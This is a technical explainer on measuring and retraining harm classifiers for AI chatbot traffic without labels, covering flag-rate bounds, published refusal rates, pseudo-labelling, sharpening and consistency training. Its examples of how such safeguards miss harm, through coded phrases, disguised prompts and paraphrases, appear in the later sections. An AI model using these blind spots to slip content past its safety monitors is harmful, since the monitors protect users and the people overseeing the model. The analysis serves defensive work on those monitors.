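An example with 100,000 texts illustrates their construction. Group B is 2,000 texts that mostly have high harm scores, and half of them are truly harmful. Group A is 4,000 texts that each have a lower harm score than at least 90% of group B. All the other texts are harmless. The texts in group A are all harmless in one version of the traffic and all harmful in the other, but both versions contain the same texts with the same scores.

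In the version where group A is harmful, there are 5,000 harmful texts, and the rule must put "harmful" in the sets of at least 4,500 of them. Group B can supply no more than 1,000, so at least 3,500 must come from group A. But the rule cannot tell which version it faces, and it will do the same when group A is harmless. It then adds a needless "harmful" label to at least 3,500 harmless texts, many of which a reviewer may have to read. In general, if m is group A's share of the traffic, θ its share of all harmful items in the version where it is harmful, and α the permitted share of failures, the excess is at least

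m × (θ − α) / θ

labels per text, here 0.04 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.035. Making the rule's choices random doesn't avoid this cost. A labelled sample from the traffic would, and Han and colleagues also calculate how large it must be.

This result applies to guarantees that must hold under every shift. Han and colleagues explicitly state that it does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known limit on how far the distributions differ.

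### What the flag rate does bound

An operator can still learn something from the traffic with no assumption about the shift. The flagged items are either harmful items that the classifier caught or harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The flag rate is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 in the first case and 0.05 × 0.36 + 0.95 × 0.0103 in the second. Both come to 0.0278. The operator can't distinguish the two cases from the flag rate alone, because it gives one equation with three unknowns (prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate).

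Neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed the flag rate. Mistaken flags therefore make up at most 2.78% of all traffic, even if every flag is wrong, which is a useful guarantee for somebody worried about inconveniencing users. A low flag rate puts almost no limit on misses, because they are among the passed items, which make up 97.22% of traffic.

Knowing the prevalence of harmful traffic can give an upper bound on recall. The classifier cannot catch more harmful items than it flags, so recall is at most the flag rate divided by the prevalence. With a flag rate of 2.78%, recall can be no higher than 55.6% if 5% of the traffic is harmful. If 1% is harmful, the formula gives a bound above 100%, which rules out nothing. Recall could be zero in either case, because all the flags might be wrong.

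To calculate recall, the operator needs the false-positive rate too:

recall = (flag rate − (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate) / prevalence

When harm is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in estimated recall. With a prevalence of exactly 1%, a false-positive rate of 1.8% implies a recall of 99.8%, while a rate of 2.2% implies 60.2%.

### Published refusal rates

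Some developers publish refusal rates from deployment. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries" during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, for classifiers trained with synthetic data generated from written rules about permitted content. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes its production figures only as refusal rates on live traffic in the first week after deployment. Developers can count refusals in all traffic without labels, but to calculate a rate for harmless queries they must know which queries are harmless or assume that nearly all of them are.

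If 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, then at most 50 in every 100,000 were harmless queries refused by mistake, whatever the true labels are. The figure doesn't give the classifiers' recall. If 0.05% of the queries were harmful, the refusals could have included all of them or none. A classifier that refused nothing would have a lower refusal rate but would catch no harmful queries.

With the previous generation of these classifiers, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant. This difference leaves out queries that the chatbot would have refused without the classifiers. It can therefore put an upper bound on the extra inconvenience to users, but not on the classifiers' total mistaken flags.

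An overall cap can also hide a high false-positive rate on one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper on the earlier system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a benchmark of much harder science questions. If queries like the GPQA questions made up one in 10,000 of all queries, wrongly flagging 26% of them would add less than 0.003 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so chemists would notice the problem long before it showed up in the average. If a model can sort the traffic by subject, an operator can calculate a flag rate for each subject without labelling anything for harm. Each rate caps the rate of mistaken flags in that part of the traffic.

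The cap also depends on the unit of counting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. So fewer than 5% of sessions contained a mistaken trigger, but this doesn't give the rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and each affected session had a single trigger, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.25% of requests.

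Besides counting hand-overs, Anthropic verified that its retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Such a check requires examples already labelled as harmful or dual-use.

### Whether real shifts are that bad

A practitioner could fairly object that all this concerns a worst case. Labels in real traffic aren't random. Most words keep their meaning from week to week, most threats look like earlier ones, and a method that fails on a contrived labelling may still work well on the labellings that occur in practice. Results from Garg and colleagues' own estimator, which relies on the classifier's confidence, support this. Its estimates came within about six percentage points of the true accuracy on most of their benchmarks, though they were much further off when the target images came from subgroups absent from training.

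But some real shifts resemble the worst case, such as the CaseLaw policy revision, which relabelled a fifth of the posts. Han and colleagues also found that averages can hide severe failures under shifts in image and action-recognition data. In a shift from sketches to photographs, prediction sets built from source labels covered 97.2% of items overall but only 45.6% in the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class, again from source labels, raised coverage of the worst class to 61.7% but nearly tripled the average size of the sets. In a shift between two action-recognition datasets, the same change had almost no effect, and coverage of the worst class stayed near zero. According to Han and colleagues, an operator could not have predicted which outcome would occur from the source thresholds alone.

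The objection is correct that assumptions can make the estimate valid. Anyone who relies on such an assumption should state it, so that others can judge whether it is plausible for this traffic. Han and colleagues likewise advise stating how the source and target data are related before using a label-free method.

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes show that a specific assumption is false. Under label shift, the flag rate must lie between the false-positive rate and the recall measured on the source data, here 2% and 80%. If the classifier flagged only 1% of live traffic, label shift alone could not explain this, barring sampling error. The full distribution of scores gives a stricter test, because under label shift it must be a mixture of the distributions measured for harmful and harmless source items. Passing either test is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, a flag rate of 2.78%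 is compatible with label shift and a recall of 80%, but the second case above has the same flag rate and a recall of 36%.

The covariate shift assumption is even harder to check. An operator can search the traffic for texts unlike any in the source data, for which the source labels offer no guidance. For texts that occur in both the source data and the traffic, unlabelled data cannot show whether the probability of harm has stayed the same.

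A looser assumption doesn't remove this difficulty. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, point out that label shift is restrictive because, for example, the symptoms of a disease may change after a pandemic. They allow the frequency of each input x within a class to change by a factor h(x), provided the factor is the same for every class. In moderation, a slang word could become three times as common among harmful posts as long as it also became three times as common among harmless ones. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that the target distribution is identified, including the labels. But with two classes and no further limits on h, almost any traffic fits some combination of prevalence and h exactly, so this assumption is even harder to refute from the traffic than label shift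 is.

An operator who doubts every exact assumption can make a rough one and accept a range for recall instead of a single figure. For example, the operator might assume that the true frequency of harm at each score is within a factor of two of the score. In the running example, there would then be between 400 and 1,600 harmful items among those flagged and between 100 and 400 among those passed, so recall would be between 50% and 94%. The range is wide, but it rests on an assumption that readers can examine and dispute. The assumption is false in the second case, where 3,200 of the passed items are harmful instead of the 200 implied by their scores, and the recall of 36% falls outside the range.

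## Pseudo-labels and sharpening

A developer who can't measure a classifier's errors on live traffic can still train the classifier on that traffic. *Semi-supervised learning* combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one. Its simplest form, *pseudo-labelling* or *self-training*, trains the classifier on its own predictions for unlabelled items as if they were true labels. This tends to make the classifier more confident, but it improves accuracy only under conditions that live traffic may not meet. When harm is rare, most of the "harmful" pseudo-labels can be wrong.

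### The algorithm

Self-training is one of the oldest semi-supervised methods. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey, describe a procedure that amounts to five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Use it to score every unlabelled item.
3. Give a pseudo-label to each item on which the classifier is confident, and add those items to the training set. Leave the others unlabelled.
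4. Train a new classifier on the labelled and pseudo-labelled items together.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unlabelled items remain, or until none passes the test of confidence.

With m labelled items and k pseudo-labelled ones, the training in step 4 minimises

loss = (1/m) × Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + (γ/k) × Σ ℓ(f(x), ỹ) + a penalty on complex models

where f(x) is the classifier's score for the text x, y is a true label and ỹ is a pseudo-label. The first sum runs over the labelled items and the second over the pseudo-labelled ones. The number γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The function ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the same logarithmic loss that developers minimise when they fit a temperature. For an item with the pseudo-label "harmful", a score of 0.95 costs 0.05 and a score of 0.29 costs 1.24. The cost is the same whether or not the item is truly harmful, so training raises the score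 either way.

*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) describes a version of pseudo-labelling for language models in which a "teacher" model produces the pseudo-labels and a newly initialised "student" trains on them. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

Step 3 has to leave some items out. Amini and colleagues point out that if the classifier pseudo-labelled everything at once, the new classifier would perform just like the old one. The old classifier already agrees with all of those labels, so there is nothing for retraining to correct.

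### Choosing the pseudo-labels

A *hard* pseudo-label is the classifier's verdict, written as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A *soft* pseudo-label is its score. For an item scored 0.80, the hard pseudo-label is 1 and the soft one is 0.80. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used soft pseudo-labels for images because they worked better than hard ones.

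The simplest test of confidence is a fixed threshold. A developer might keep "harmful" pseudo-labels for scores of at least 0.95 and "harmless" ones for scores of at most 0.05. A stricter threshold makes the remaining pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) shows this on an image-segmentation benchmark, where the share of predictions kept falls sharply as the threshold rises.

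Adaptive methods change the threshold during training. One option in the survey by Amini and colleagues sets each class's threshold at the average prediction for that class. Another keeps the most confident share of items and raises that share each round until it reaches half. For classifiers that combine the votes of many simpler ones, such as random forests, a developer can choose the threshold that minimises an upper bound on the error rate among the items kept. That bound is tight if the classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary, where it is least confident.

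All these rules depend on the classifier's confident predictions being mostly correct on the unlabelled data. If the classifier is calibrated on the traffic, at least 95% of the pseudo-labels that pass a threshold of 0.95 will be right. If it is overconfident, the share could be much lower, and the developer could not tell from the traffic. Pseudo-labelling therefore works only if the classifier already has some of the calibration that an operator would hope to get from it.

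Liu, He and Liu found that many wrong predictions had confidence as high as correct ones, but they needed a labelled subset to discover this. They propose also looking at how a model spreads the remaining probability over the classes it didn't choose, and distrusting a prediction if one of those classes stands out. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, there is just one class left over, so the criterion reduces to confidence. It might be more useful for a guard that chooses among many categories of harm.

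### Sharpening

*Sharpening* moves soft pseudo-labels towards 0 or 1 before the classifier trains on them. It raises each class's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature between 0 and 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a harm score s,

sharpened score = s^(1/T) / (s^(1/T) + (1 − s)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. If the classifier trains until it reproduces this target exactly, the next round raises the score to 0.967, and the one after that raises it to 0.999.

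The pattern is easier to see in odds. Dividing the sharpened score by its complement cancels the denominator, leaving

sharpened odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

and after n rounds the odds are the original odds to the power (1/T)^n. A score of 0.70 has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Squaring gives 5.44, and squaring again gives 29.6, which are the odds for scores of 0.845 and 0.967.

Sharpening raises a score's odds to a power above 1, so it leaves the score unchanged only when the odds are zero, one or infinity, which correspond to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The fixed point at 0.5 is unstable. At a temperature of 0.5, seven rounds move a score of 0.51 to 0.994 and a score of 0.49 to 0.006, although the classifier was initially almost equally unsure about both. As the temperature approaches zero, a single round is enough to turn the soft pseudo-label into a hard one.

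Sharpening multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, as temperature scaling does, but with a temperature below 1. All six temperatures that Hu fitted to general-purpose models were well above 1, so sharpening would have moved those models' scores the wrong way.

The formula does not depend on how often the classifier is right. Suppose 100 items have a score of 0.70. If 70 of them are harmful, the scores are calibrated, and two rounds of sharpening raise them to about 0.97, which is 27 percentage points too high. If 97 of them are harmful, the same two rounds make the scores almost exactly right.

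At T = 1 there is no sharpening, and each item's target is its own current score. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two logits is the score minus the target, so it is zero for every item and the loss doesn't push any score up or down. If an item scored 0.70 has a sharpened target of 0.845, the slope is −0.145, and training widens the gap between the logits.

Arazo and colleagues get a similar effect by adding a penalty on *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the predictions are. For one item with two classes it is

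entropy = −s × ln(s) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − s)

Entropy is largest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. It falls from 0.61 to 0.43 as the score rises from 0.70 to 0.845. Minimising it moves each score away from 0.5, towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer, and scores stay put at the same three points, 0, 0.5 and 1.

### How accuracy can rise

The derivation so far assumes that each item's score can change independently of the others. If that were true, no score would cross 0.5 and only the classifier's confidence would change, as with temperature scaling.

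Real classifiers compute every score with the same parameters, so training on one item also changes the scores of others. Suppose a classifier recognises an old slang term for a drug but not a new one. Some unlabelled posts offer the drug for sale using both terms, and the old term alone is enough for a score of 0.97, so these posts get the pseudo-label "harmful". Retraining on them teaches the classifier to associate the new term with harm. The score of a post that uses only the new term might then rise from 0.30 to 0.80, and the classifier would catch a post it previously missed, without any new human labels.

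This works because posts with the new term resemble posts with the old one. The general condition is the *cluster assumption*, that items in a dense group of similar items probably belong to the same class. One version, *low-density separation*, is the assumption that the boundary between classes lies where there are few items. When this holds, confident pseudo-labels spread outwards through each group, and the boundary settles in the sparse region between groups.

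In content moderation, the assumption often fails. A support forum for people with addictions may use the same two slang terms as the dealers, and training on the pseudo-labels would then make the classifier flag the forum. The matched requests in XSTest are close neighbours with different labels, and Young's disguised prompts are harmful texts that lie among harmless ones. CaseLaw's policy revision changed the labels but not the posts, so any groups in the text stayed the same.

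Amini and colleagues summarise theoretical work which concludes that unlabelled data help only if the distribution of the inputs is connected with the function the classifier has to learn. Without strong assumptions about the labels, unlabelled data aren't guaranteed to reduce the number of labelled examples needed. The cluster assumption supplies such a connection. Like label shift and covariate shift, it is a claim about the labels, so unlabelled traffic can't fully confirm it. An operator can check whether the texts form groups, but has to read some texts from each group to check whether they share a label.

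### Pseudo-labels on traffic with 1% harm

Of the 2,780 items that the earlier classifier flags out of 100,000, 1,980 are harmless. If a developer turns every verdict into a hard pseudo-label, 97.8% of all the pseudo-labels are right, but 71% of the "harmful" ones are wrong. The flagged items also include 800 of the 1,000 harmful items in the traffic, so they supply most of the available examples of harm. The other 200 are labelled "harmless" because the classifier missed them.

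The effect of a confidence threshold depends entirely on the scores. The table shows the rule from above, with cut-offs at 0.95 and 0.05, applied to three classifiers that give identical verdicts but different scores. Each classifier gives one score to all flagged items and another to all passed items.

| Scores of flagged and passed items | "Harmful" pseudo-labels kept | "Harmless" pseudo-labels kept | Wrong pseudo-labels |
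|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 (overconfident) | 2,780 | 97,220 | 2,180 |
| 0.976 and 0.169 (calibrated on a balanced benchmark) | 2,780 | 0 | 1,980 |
| 0.288 and 0.002 (calibrated on this traffic) | 0 | 97,220 | 200 |

All of the overconfident classifier's pseudo-labels pass the threshold, which therefore removes none of the errors. If the new classifier fitted these pseudo-labels exactly, its scores would imply 2,780 harmful items when there are 1,000.

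The classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark does worse because its threshold discards pseudo-labels that are nearly all correct and keeps ones that are mostly wrong.

With scores calibrated on the traffic itself, 99.8% of the 97,220 pseudo-labels kept are correct, but all of them are "harmless", including 200 given to harmful text. Retraining therefore adds no examples labelled "harmful". Lowering the cut-off for "harmful" to 0.25 would add 2,780 pseudo-labels, 71% of them wrong. A real classifier's scores would be more spread out, so a few flagrantly harmful items might pass the 0.95 threshold and be labelled correctly, but the classifier already catches those.

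Soft pseudo-labels avoid the cut-offs, but sharpening has its own problem with rare harm. When scores are calibrated, most harmful items may score below 0.5, and sharpening pushes everything below 0.5 towards zero. Starting from the calibrated scores in the last row, and supposing that the classifier fits each round's targets exactly, a temperature of 0.5 has this effect:

| | Score of flagged items | Harmful items implied by all the scores |
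|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 0.288 | 1,000 |
| After one round | 0.140 | about 390 |
| After two rounds | 0.026 | about 72 |
| After three rounds | 0.0007 | about 2 |

The true number is 1,000 throughout. If the operator flagged items scoring above 0.15, recall would fall from 80% to zero after the first round, unless the operator lowered the threshold to match. In practice, the classifier also has to fit the labelled data in the loss, which would slow this decline by an amount that depends on γ and on how closely the labelled texts resemble the traffic.

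### Confirmation bias and the majority class

In semi-supervised learning, confirmation bias occurs when a classifier fits its own wrong pseudo-labels and becomes more certain of them. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless post with a score of 0.70. After two rounds of sharpening at a temperature of 0.5, its confidence in that error is 97%, and the scores of similar posts will have moved in the same direction. A fixed threshold that may have kept the original post out of the training set now lets it in.

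Arazo and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They trained a network with either 500 or 4,000 labelled images and treated the rest of the training images as unlabelled. Two changes reduced the problem. One was *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. The other was a minimum of 16 labelled images in each training batch of 100, since with 500 labels a batch would otherwise contain only about one. The error rates on validation images were:

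| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Plain pseudo-labelling can fail badly when the first classifier is weak. Its test error was 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for supervised training on the same number of labels and no unlabelled images. The comparison is rough because the supervised network also had extra regularisation. Arazo and colleagues also found that both changes made the network less certain about its wrong predictions.

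Not all of these remedies would carry over to a deployed safety classifier. Showing the network more labelled images helps because the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same collection. An operator's labels come from source data, so repeating them more often fits the classifier more closely to that data, even where the traffic differs from it.

Training can also push a classifier towards the more common class. Early on, when most predictions are poor, a network can lower its loss by assigning every item to the same class. Sharpening or an entropy penalty encourages this, because a classifier that confidently assigns every item to one class has zero entropy. Arazo and colleagues therefore add another penalty, which grows as the average prediction over a batch departs from an assumed share for each class. They assume that all classes are equally common.

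In their experiments with 500 labels, a strong entropy penalty greatly increased the error when the class penalty was weak. With a weight of 0.1 on the class penalty, raising the weight on entropy from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 22.9% to 84.0%. A network that put every photograph in one class would have an error of 90%. With a weight of 0.8 on the class penalty and 2 on entropy, the error was 25.9%.

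For a safety classifier, assuming equal classes means assuming that half the traffic is harmful, which is the assumption behind batch calibration. In the two-class case, with an average score of a, the penalty is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / a) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / (1 − a))

The penalty is zero when the average predicted probability of harm is 0.5 and 1.61 when it is 0.01, so it penalises a calibrated classifier on traffic with 1% harm. A developer could replace the equal class shares with the true prevalence, but would first have to know it. Without the penalty, the entropy term may make the classifier stop predicting the rare class. Arazo and colleagues studied only balanced classes and left unbalanced ones to future work.

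Liu, He and Liu describe a milder form of this bias in image segmentation, where confidence thresholds can leave out pixels from rare classes even when the model has labelled them correctly. Each round then adds more of the common classes, and the rare ones become more underrepresented. In moderation, users can also influence what a classifier learns from the traffic, because they write it.

### WILDS 2.0

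*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) was an early large test of these methods on realistic data, and it included a toxicity classifier. The paper added unlabelled data to eight datasets, two of them text, and compared several semi-supervised methods with ordinary supervised training. The eight datasets are together known as WILDS 2.0.

CivilComments contains online article comments that crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not. The researchers trained the classifier on 269,038 labelled comments and 1,551,515 unlabelled ones, then scored it on 16 groups. Each group combines one of eight identities mentioned in a comment, such as Muslim or female, with one of the two labels. The main result is the accuracy in the worst group. Since all comments in a group have the same true label, this accuracy is either the recall on toxic comments that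 mention one identity or the share of harmless comments mentioning it that the classifier passes.

The other dataset consists of Amazon reviews, and the task is to predict the number of stars from the text. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled reviews by 1,252 people and unlabelled reviews by 1,334 others, and tested it on reviews by the second group. The main result for this dataset is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the classifier was more accurate for 90% of reviewers.

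Sagawa and colleagues used hard pseudo-labels, regenerated in every batch, with a confidence threshold between 0.7 and 0.95. They raised the weight on the pseudo-labels steadily from zero over the first 40% of training, because early predictions are mostly wrong. They had held back the true labels of the "unlabelled" texts, and they also trained a classifier on those labels. This gives a rough upper limit on what pseudo-labelling could achieve if every pseudo-label were right. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over repeated runs.

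| Training | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no unlabelled data | 66.6% (1.6) | 54.2% (0.8) |
| With pseudo-labels | 66.9% (2.6) | 52.3% (1.1) |
| With true labels on the extra data | 69.4% (0.6) | 56.4% (0.8) |

The 0.3 percentage point gain on CivilComments is far smaller than the variation between runs. The 1.9 point fall on Amazon is more than twice its standard error, even with three runs of each method, the fewest the researchers used for any dataset. So the pseudo-labels probably hurt performance somewhat on the Amazon reviews and had no detectable effect on the CivilComments data.

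Average accuracy on the comments was about 90% with or without pseudo-labels, far above the worst group's 67%. Training with true labels on all 1.55 million extra comments, which made the labelled dataset nearly seven times as large, raised the worst group's accuracy by only 2.8 points, so about three in ten comments in that group were still misclassified. Sagawa and colleagues note that supervised classifiers are known to do poorly on some subgroups even with large labelled datasets.

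The test was also easier for pseudo-labelling than live traffic would be. The unlabelled comments come from the same collection as the labelled ones, and 92% of them appeared under the same articles. The benchmark lists them as coming from an "extra domain" only because they lack identity annotations. Sagawa and colleagues chose the threshold and other settings by comparing ten random configurations on labelled validation data, which were separate from the test items but came from the same distribution of comments or reviewers. An operator with only unlabelled traffic could not tune the method this way, and the researchers say better tuning procedures are needed in future work.

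Across the benchmark, pseudo-labelling applied to seven of the eight datasets and did worse than supervised training on six, though some of the differences were small. The largest fall in accuracy, from 82.0% to 67.7%, was on images of lymph-node tissue from a new hospital, though results from that dataset vary a lot between runs. Accuracy on images from the original hospitals rose slightly, from 90.6% to 91.3%, so a developer who checked only those images would have seen an improvement.

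Noisy Student did better on the same tissue images, with 86.7%. It trains a teacher fully on the labelled data before producing any pseudo-labels, and it updates them much less often. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly changing pseudo-labels may hurt performance on new data. FixMatch, which adds a consistency penalty, refreshes its pseudo-labels in every batch and reached only 71.0%. Sagawa and colleagues left both methods out of the text comparison because they depend on altered copies of the inputs, which the study defined only for images.

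These results date from 2021, and the text classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than most current guard models. A modern guard might benefit more, because a better initial classifier makes fewer wrong pseudo-labels, as the results with 500 and 4,000 labelled photographs illustrate. But when harmful traffic is rare, even a low false-positive rate could make many of the guard's "harmful" pseudo-labels wrong.

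Developers can also use unlabelled text without pseudo-labels through *continued pre-training*. The developer trains the model to predict missing words in the new text, then fine-tunes it on labelled examples. Shi reports that this often works better than more elaborate self-training when the data have shifted or unlabelled text is scarce. In WILDS 2.0 it beat pseudo-labelling on the Amazon reviews, at 53.9%, but was no better than plain supervised training on either text dataset. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this is because the model's original training text already resembled comments and reviews. Continued pre-training can't reinforce a wrong verdict, because the correct answer for each missing word comes from the text, but those answers carry no information about which texts break the policy.

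## Consistency penalties

A *consistency penalty* is a training loss that grows when a classifier gives different scores to altered versions of the same text. It needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to live traffic. In the main test on safety data, methods that combine the penalty with pseudo-labels improved a classifier on prompts like those it had trained on, but gave mixed results on other datasets. The penalty can't correct a classifier that makes the same mistake on every version of a text.

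### The loss

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, give the basic form. The developer alters each unlabelled item u twice at random, which produces two versions, u′ and u″, and compares the classifier's probabilities for them:

penalty = Σ ‖p(u′) − p(u″)‖²

The sum runs over the unlabelled items. With two classes, each term is 2 × (s′ − s″)², where s′ and s″ are the harm scores of the two versions. Scores of 0.90 and 0.30 give a penalty of 0.72. If the two scores are equal, such as both 0.90 or both 0.02, the penalty is zero whatever the true label is.

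The developer adds the penalty to the usual loss on labelled items:

total loss = loss on labelled items + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The labelled items are essential, because a classifier that gave every text the same score would have a penalty of zero.

A common way to alter text is *back-translation*, which is translating it into another language and back. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used it with a one-sided penalty, which in each update held the original's score fixed and moved only the altered version's score towards it. Their classifier, trained on 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, misjudged 4.2% of test reviews, fewer than the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

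### FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch

FixMatch, the method that Sohn and colleagues introduced, combines consistency with pseudo-labels. For each unlabelled item in a training batch, it works as follows:

1. Make a weakly altered version. For a photograph, this means flipping it or shifting it slightly.
2. Score the weak version. If the classifier's confidence is at least 0.95, turn its verdict into a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the item this time.
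3. Make a strongly altered version. For a photograph, this means distorting it heavily. For a text, it usually means paraphrasing it.
4. Score the strong version, and compute the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and that score.

With N unlabelled items in the batch, including the skipped ones, the unlabelled part of the loss is

(1/N) × Σ 1[confidence on weak version ≥ 0.95] × H(pseudo-label, p(strong version))

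where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and H is the cross-entropy. Suppose the weak version of a post scores 0.97, so that its pseudo-label is "harmful", and a paraphrase scores 0.60. The cost is −ln(0.60), or 0.51, and training raises the paraphrase's score. If the weak version had scored 0.90, the post would have added nothing to the loss, however much the paraphrase's score differed.

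Ordinary pseudo-labelling trains the classifier on the same version of an example that supplied the pseudo-label. FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from an easy version and trains on a harder one, so the classifier can still learn from examples it is already sure of. On CIFAR-10, with 250 labelled photographs, Sohn and colleagues measured an error of 49.8% for pseudo-labelling alone and 5.1% for FixMatch. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 16.1% and 4.3%. CIFAR-10 is a favourable test because its ten classes are equally common and distorting a photograph does not change its correct label.

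The confidence test in step 2 uses only the classifier's current prediction. Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, show photographs that kept a wrong pseudo-label until the end of FixMatch training. Their method also uses earlier predictions, by averaging the margin (the logit of the predicted class minus the largest other logit) over the course of training. A text whose margins towards "harmful" were −3, −2, 1 and 4 has an average of 0, while one that stayed at 4 has an average of 4, although the classifier is now equally confident about both. To choose a cut-off, they assign 5% of the unlabelled items to an invented class, which is certain to be wrong. An ordinary item counts only if its average margin is above the 95th percentile for these mislabelled items.

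*MultiMatch* (Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues, 2025) adds a form of voting. The classifier has three output layers, called heads, on top of one shared model, and each head is trained on pseudo-labels from the other two. If those two are both confident and agree, the item gets the normal weight. If only one is confident, the item gets that head's label and a larger weight, because it is probably difficult but informative. The method drops the item if neither is confident, or if both are confident but disagree. It also sets a separate threshold for each class.

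Both methods remove unstable pseudo-labels. A mistake that the classifier has made confidently since the start of training would pass MarginMatch's test, and probably MultiMatch's too, because MultiMatch's three heads share most of their parameters.

### Paraphrases that change the label

A consistency penalty assumes that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. Xie and colleagues require a valid alteration to satisfy f\*(x) = f\*(x̂), where f\* is a perfect classifier, x is the original and x̂ is the altered version.

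In moderation, a few words may make a request harmful. For example, a long request for help with a short story may include one sentence asking for a working recipe for a poison. If back-translation drops that sentence, the remaining request is harmless, but FixMatch still gives it the original's pseudo-label, "harmful". If the classifier correctly scores the new version at 0.10, the loss is 2.30, and training raises the score. Over many such cases, the classifier would learn to flag harmless requests for help with stories.

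Xie and colleagues met a similar problem when classifying texts by topic, because back-translation gives little control over which words it keeps. They instead replaced only the words that carried little information and kept the keywords. To do the same, a developer of a safety classifier would need to know which words make a text harmful.

Another approach is to filter the paraphrases. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to give all paraphrases of a chatbot's reply the same score, without using harm labels. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then judged whether each one kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on 1,379 pairs of ordinary sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4, their threshold for a true paraphrase.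 Accepting only the judge's most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the judge then found just 6.5% of the true paraphrases.

Most of the wrongly accepted pairs were close in meaning, since 94% of all accepted pairs had a rating of at least 3. But a small difference in meaning can change a verdict under a content policy. One pair in the study was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". The first excludes everyone and the second excludes only people without permission, which would matter if the sentence were about a shop and its customers.

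Labels would reduce this difficulty. *UniGuard* trains a guard on several labelled versions of each case, and draws together the guard's internal representations of versions only if they share a label. If a version had lost its harmful content, its label would differ and training would keep it apart from the others, but this check is impossible on unlabelled traffic.

### Code words

Paraphrases that preserve the label perfectly still can't teach a classifier about a kind of harm that it has never seen labelled. Xie and colleagues explain why with a graph. Each text is a point, and a line joins two texts if an alteration can turn one into the other. If no alteration ever changes a label, all the texts in a connected group have the same label, and one labelled text settles it for the whole group. A group without a labelled text remains undetermined. With m labelled texts drawn at random, the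 probability that a new text falls into an undetermined group is

Σ P_i × (1 − P_i)^m

where P_i is the share of texts in group i. Take a group that makes up 0.1% of texts. The probability that it contains no labelled text is 82% with 200 labels and 14% with 2,000. The formula assumes that new texts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If a group appears only in live traffic, no number of source labels will reach it.

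One such group could be the 250 posts in the earlier example that contain the coded phrase for selling drugs, all of which the classifier missed. Suppose the classifier gives each of them a score of 0.02. A paraphrasing model that can't detect the coded meaning either will probably copy the phrase, and the paraphrases will also score 0.02. The squared penalty is then zero for all 250 posts, although every verdict is wrong. FixMatch makes this slightly worse. A score of 0.02 means 98% confidence in "harmless", which passes the threshold, so training pushes the scores even lower.

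Now suppose that the paraphrasing model correctly replaces the phrase with plain words, which the classifier scores at 0.96. A developer could notice the missed harm from the difference between the two scores. But FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from the version close to the original, so it also labels the plain wording "harmless". This gives an unlabelled loss of 3.2, which training reduces by wrongly lowering the plain wording's score. Labelled examples with the plain wording would counteract this.

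The method of Pinneri and Louizos could fail in a similar way. They choose one target score for all the paraphrases. If a few paraphrases look much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile of the safety scores, which limits the influence of those few. A single paraphrase that spelled out the coded phrase would be such an outlier, and training would pull its score towards "safe".

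### What agreement shows about correctness

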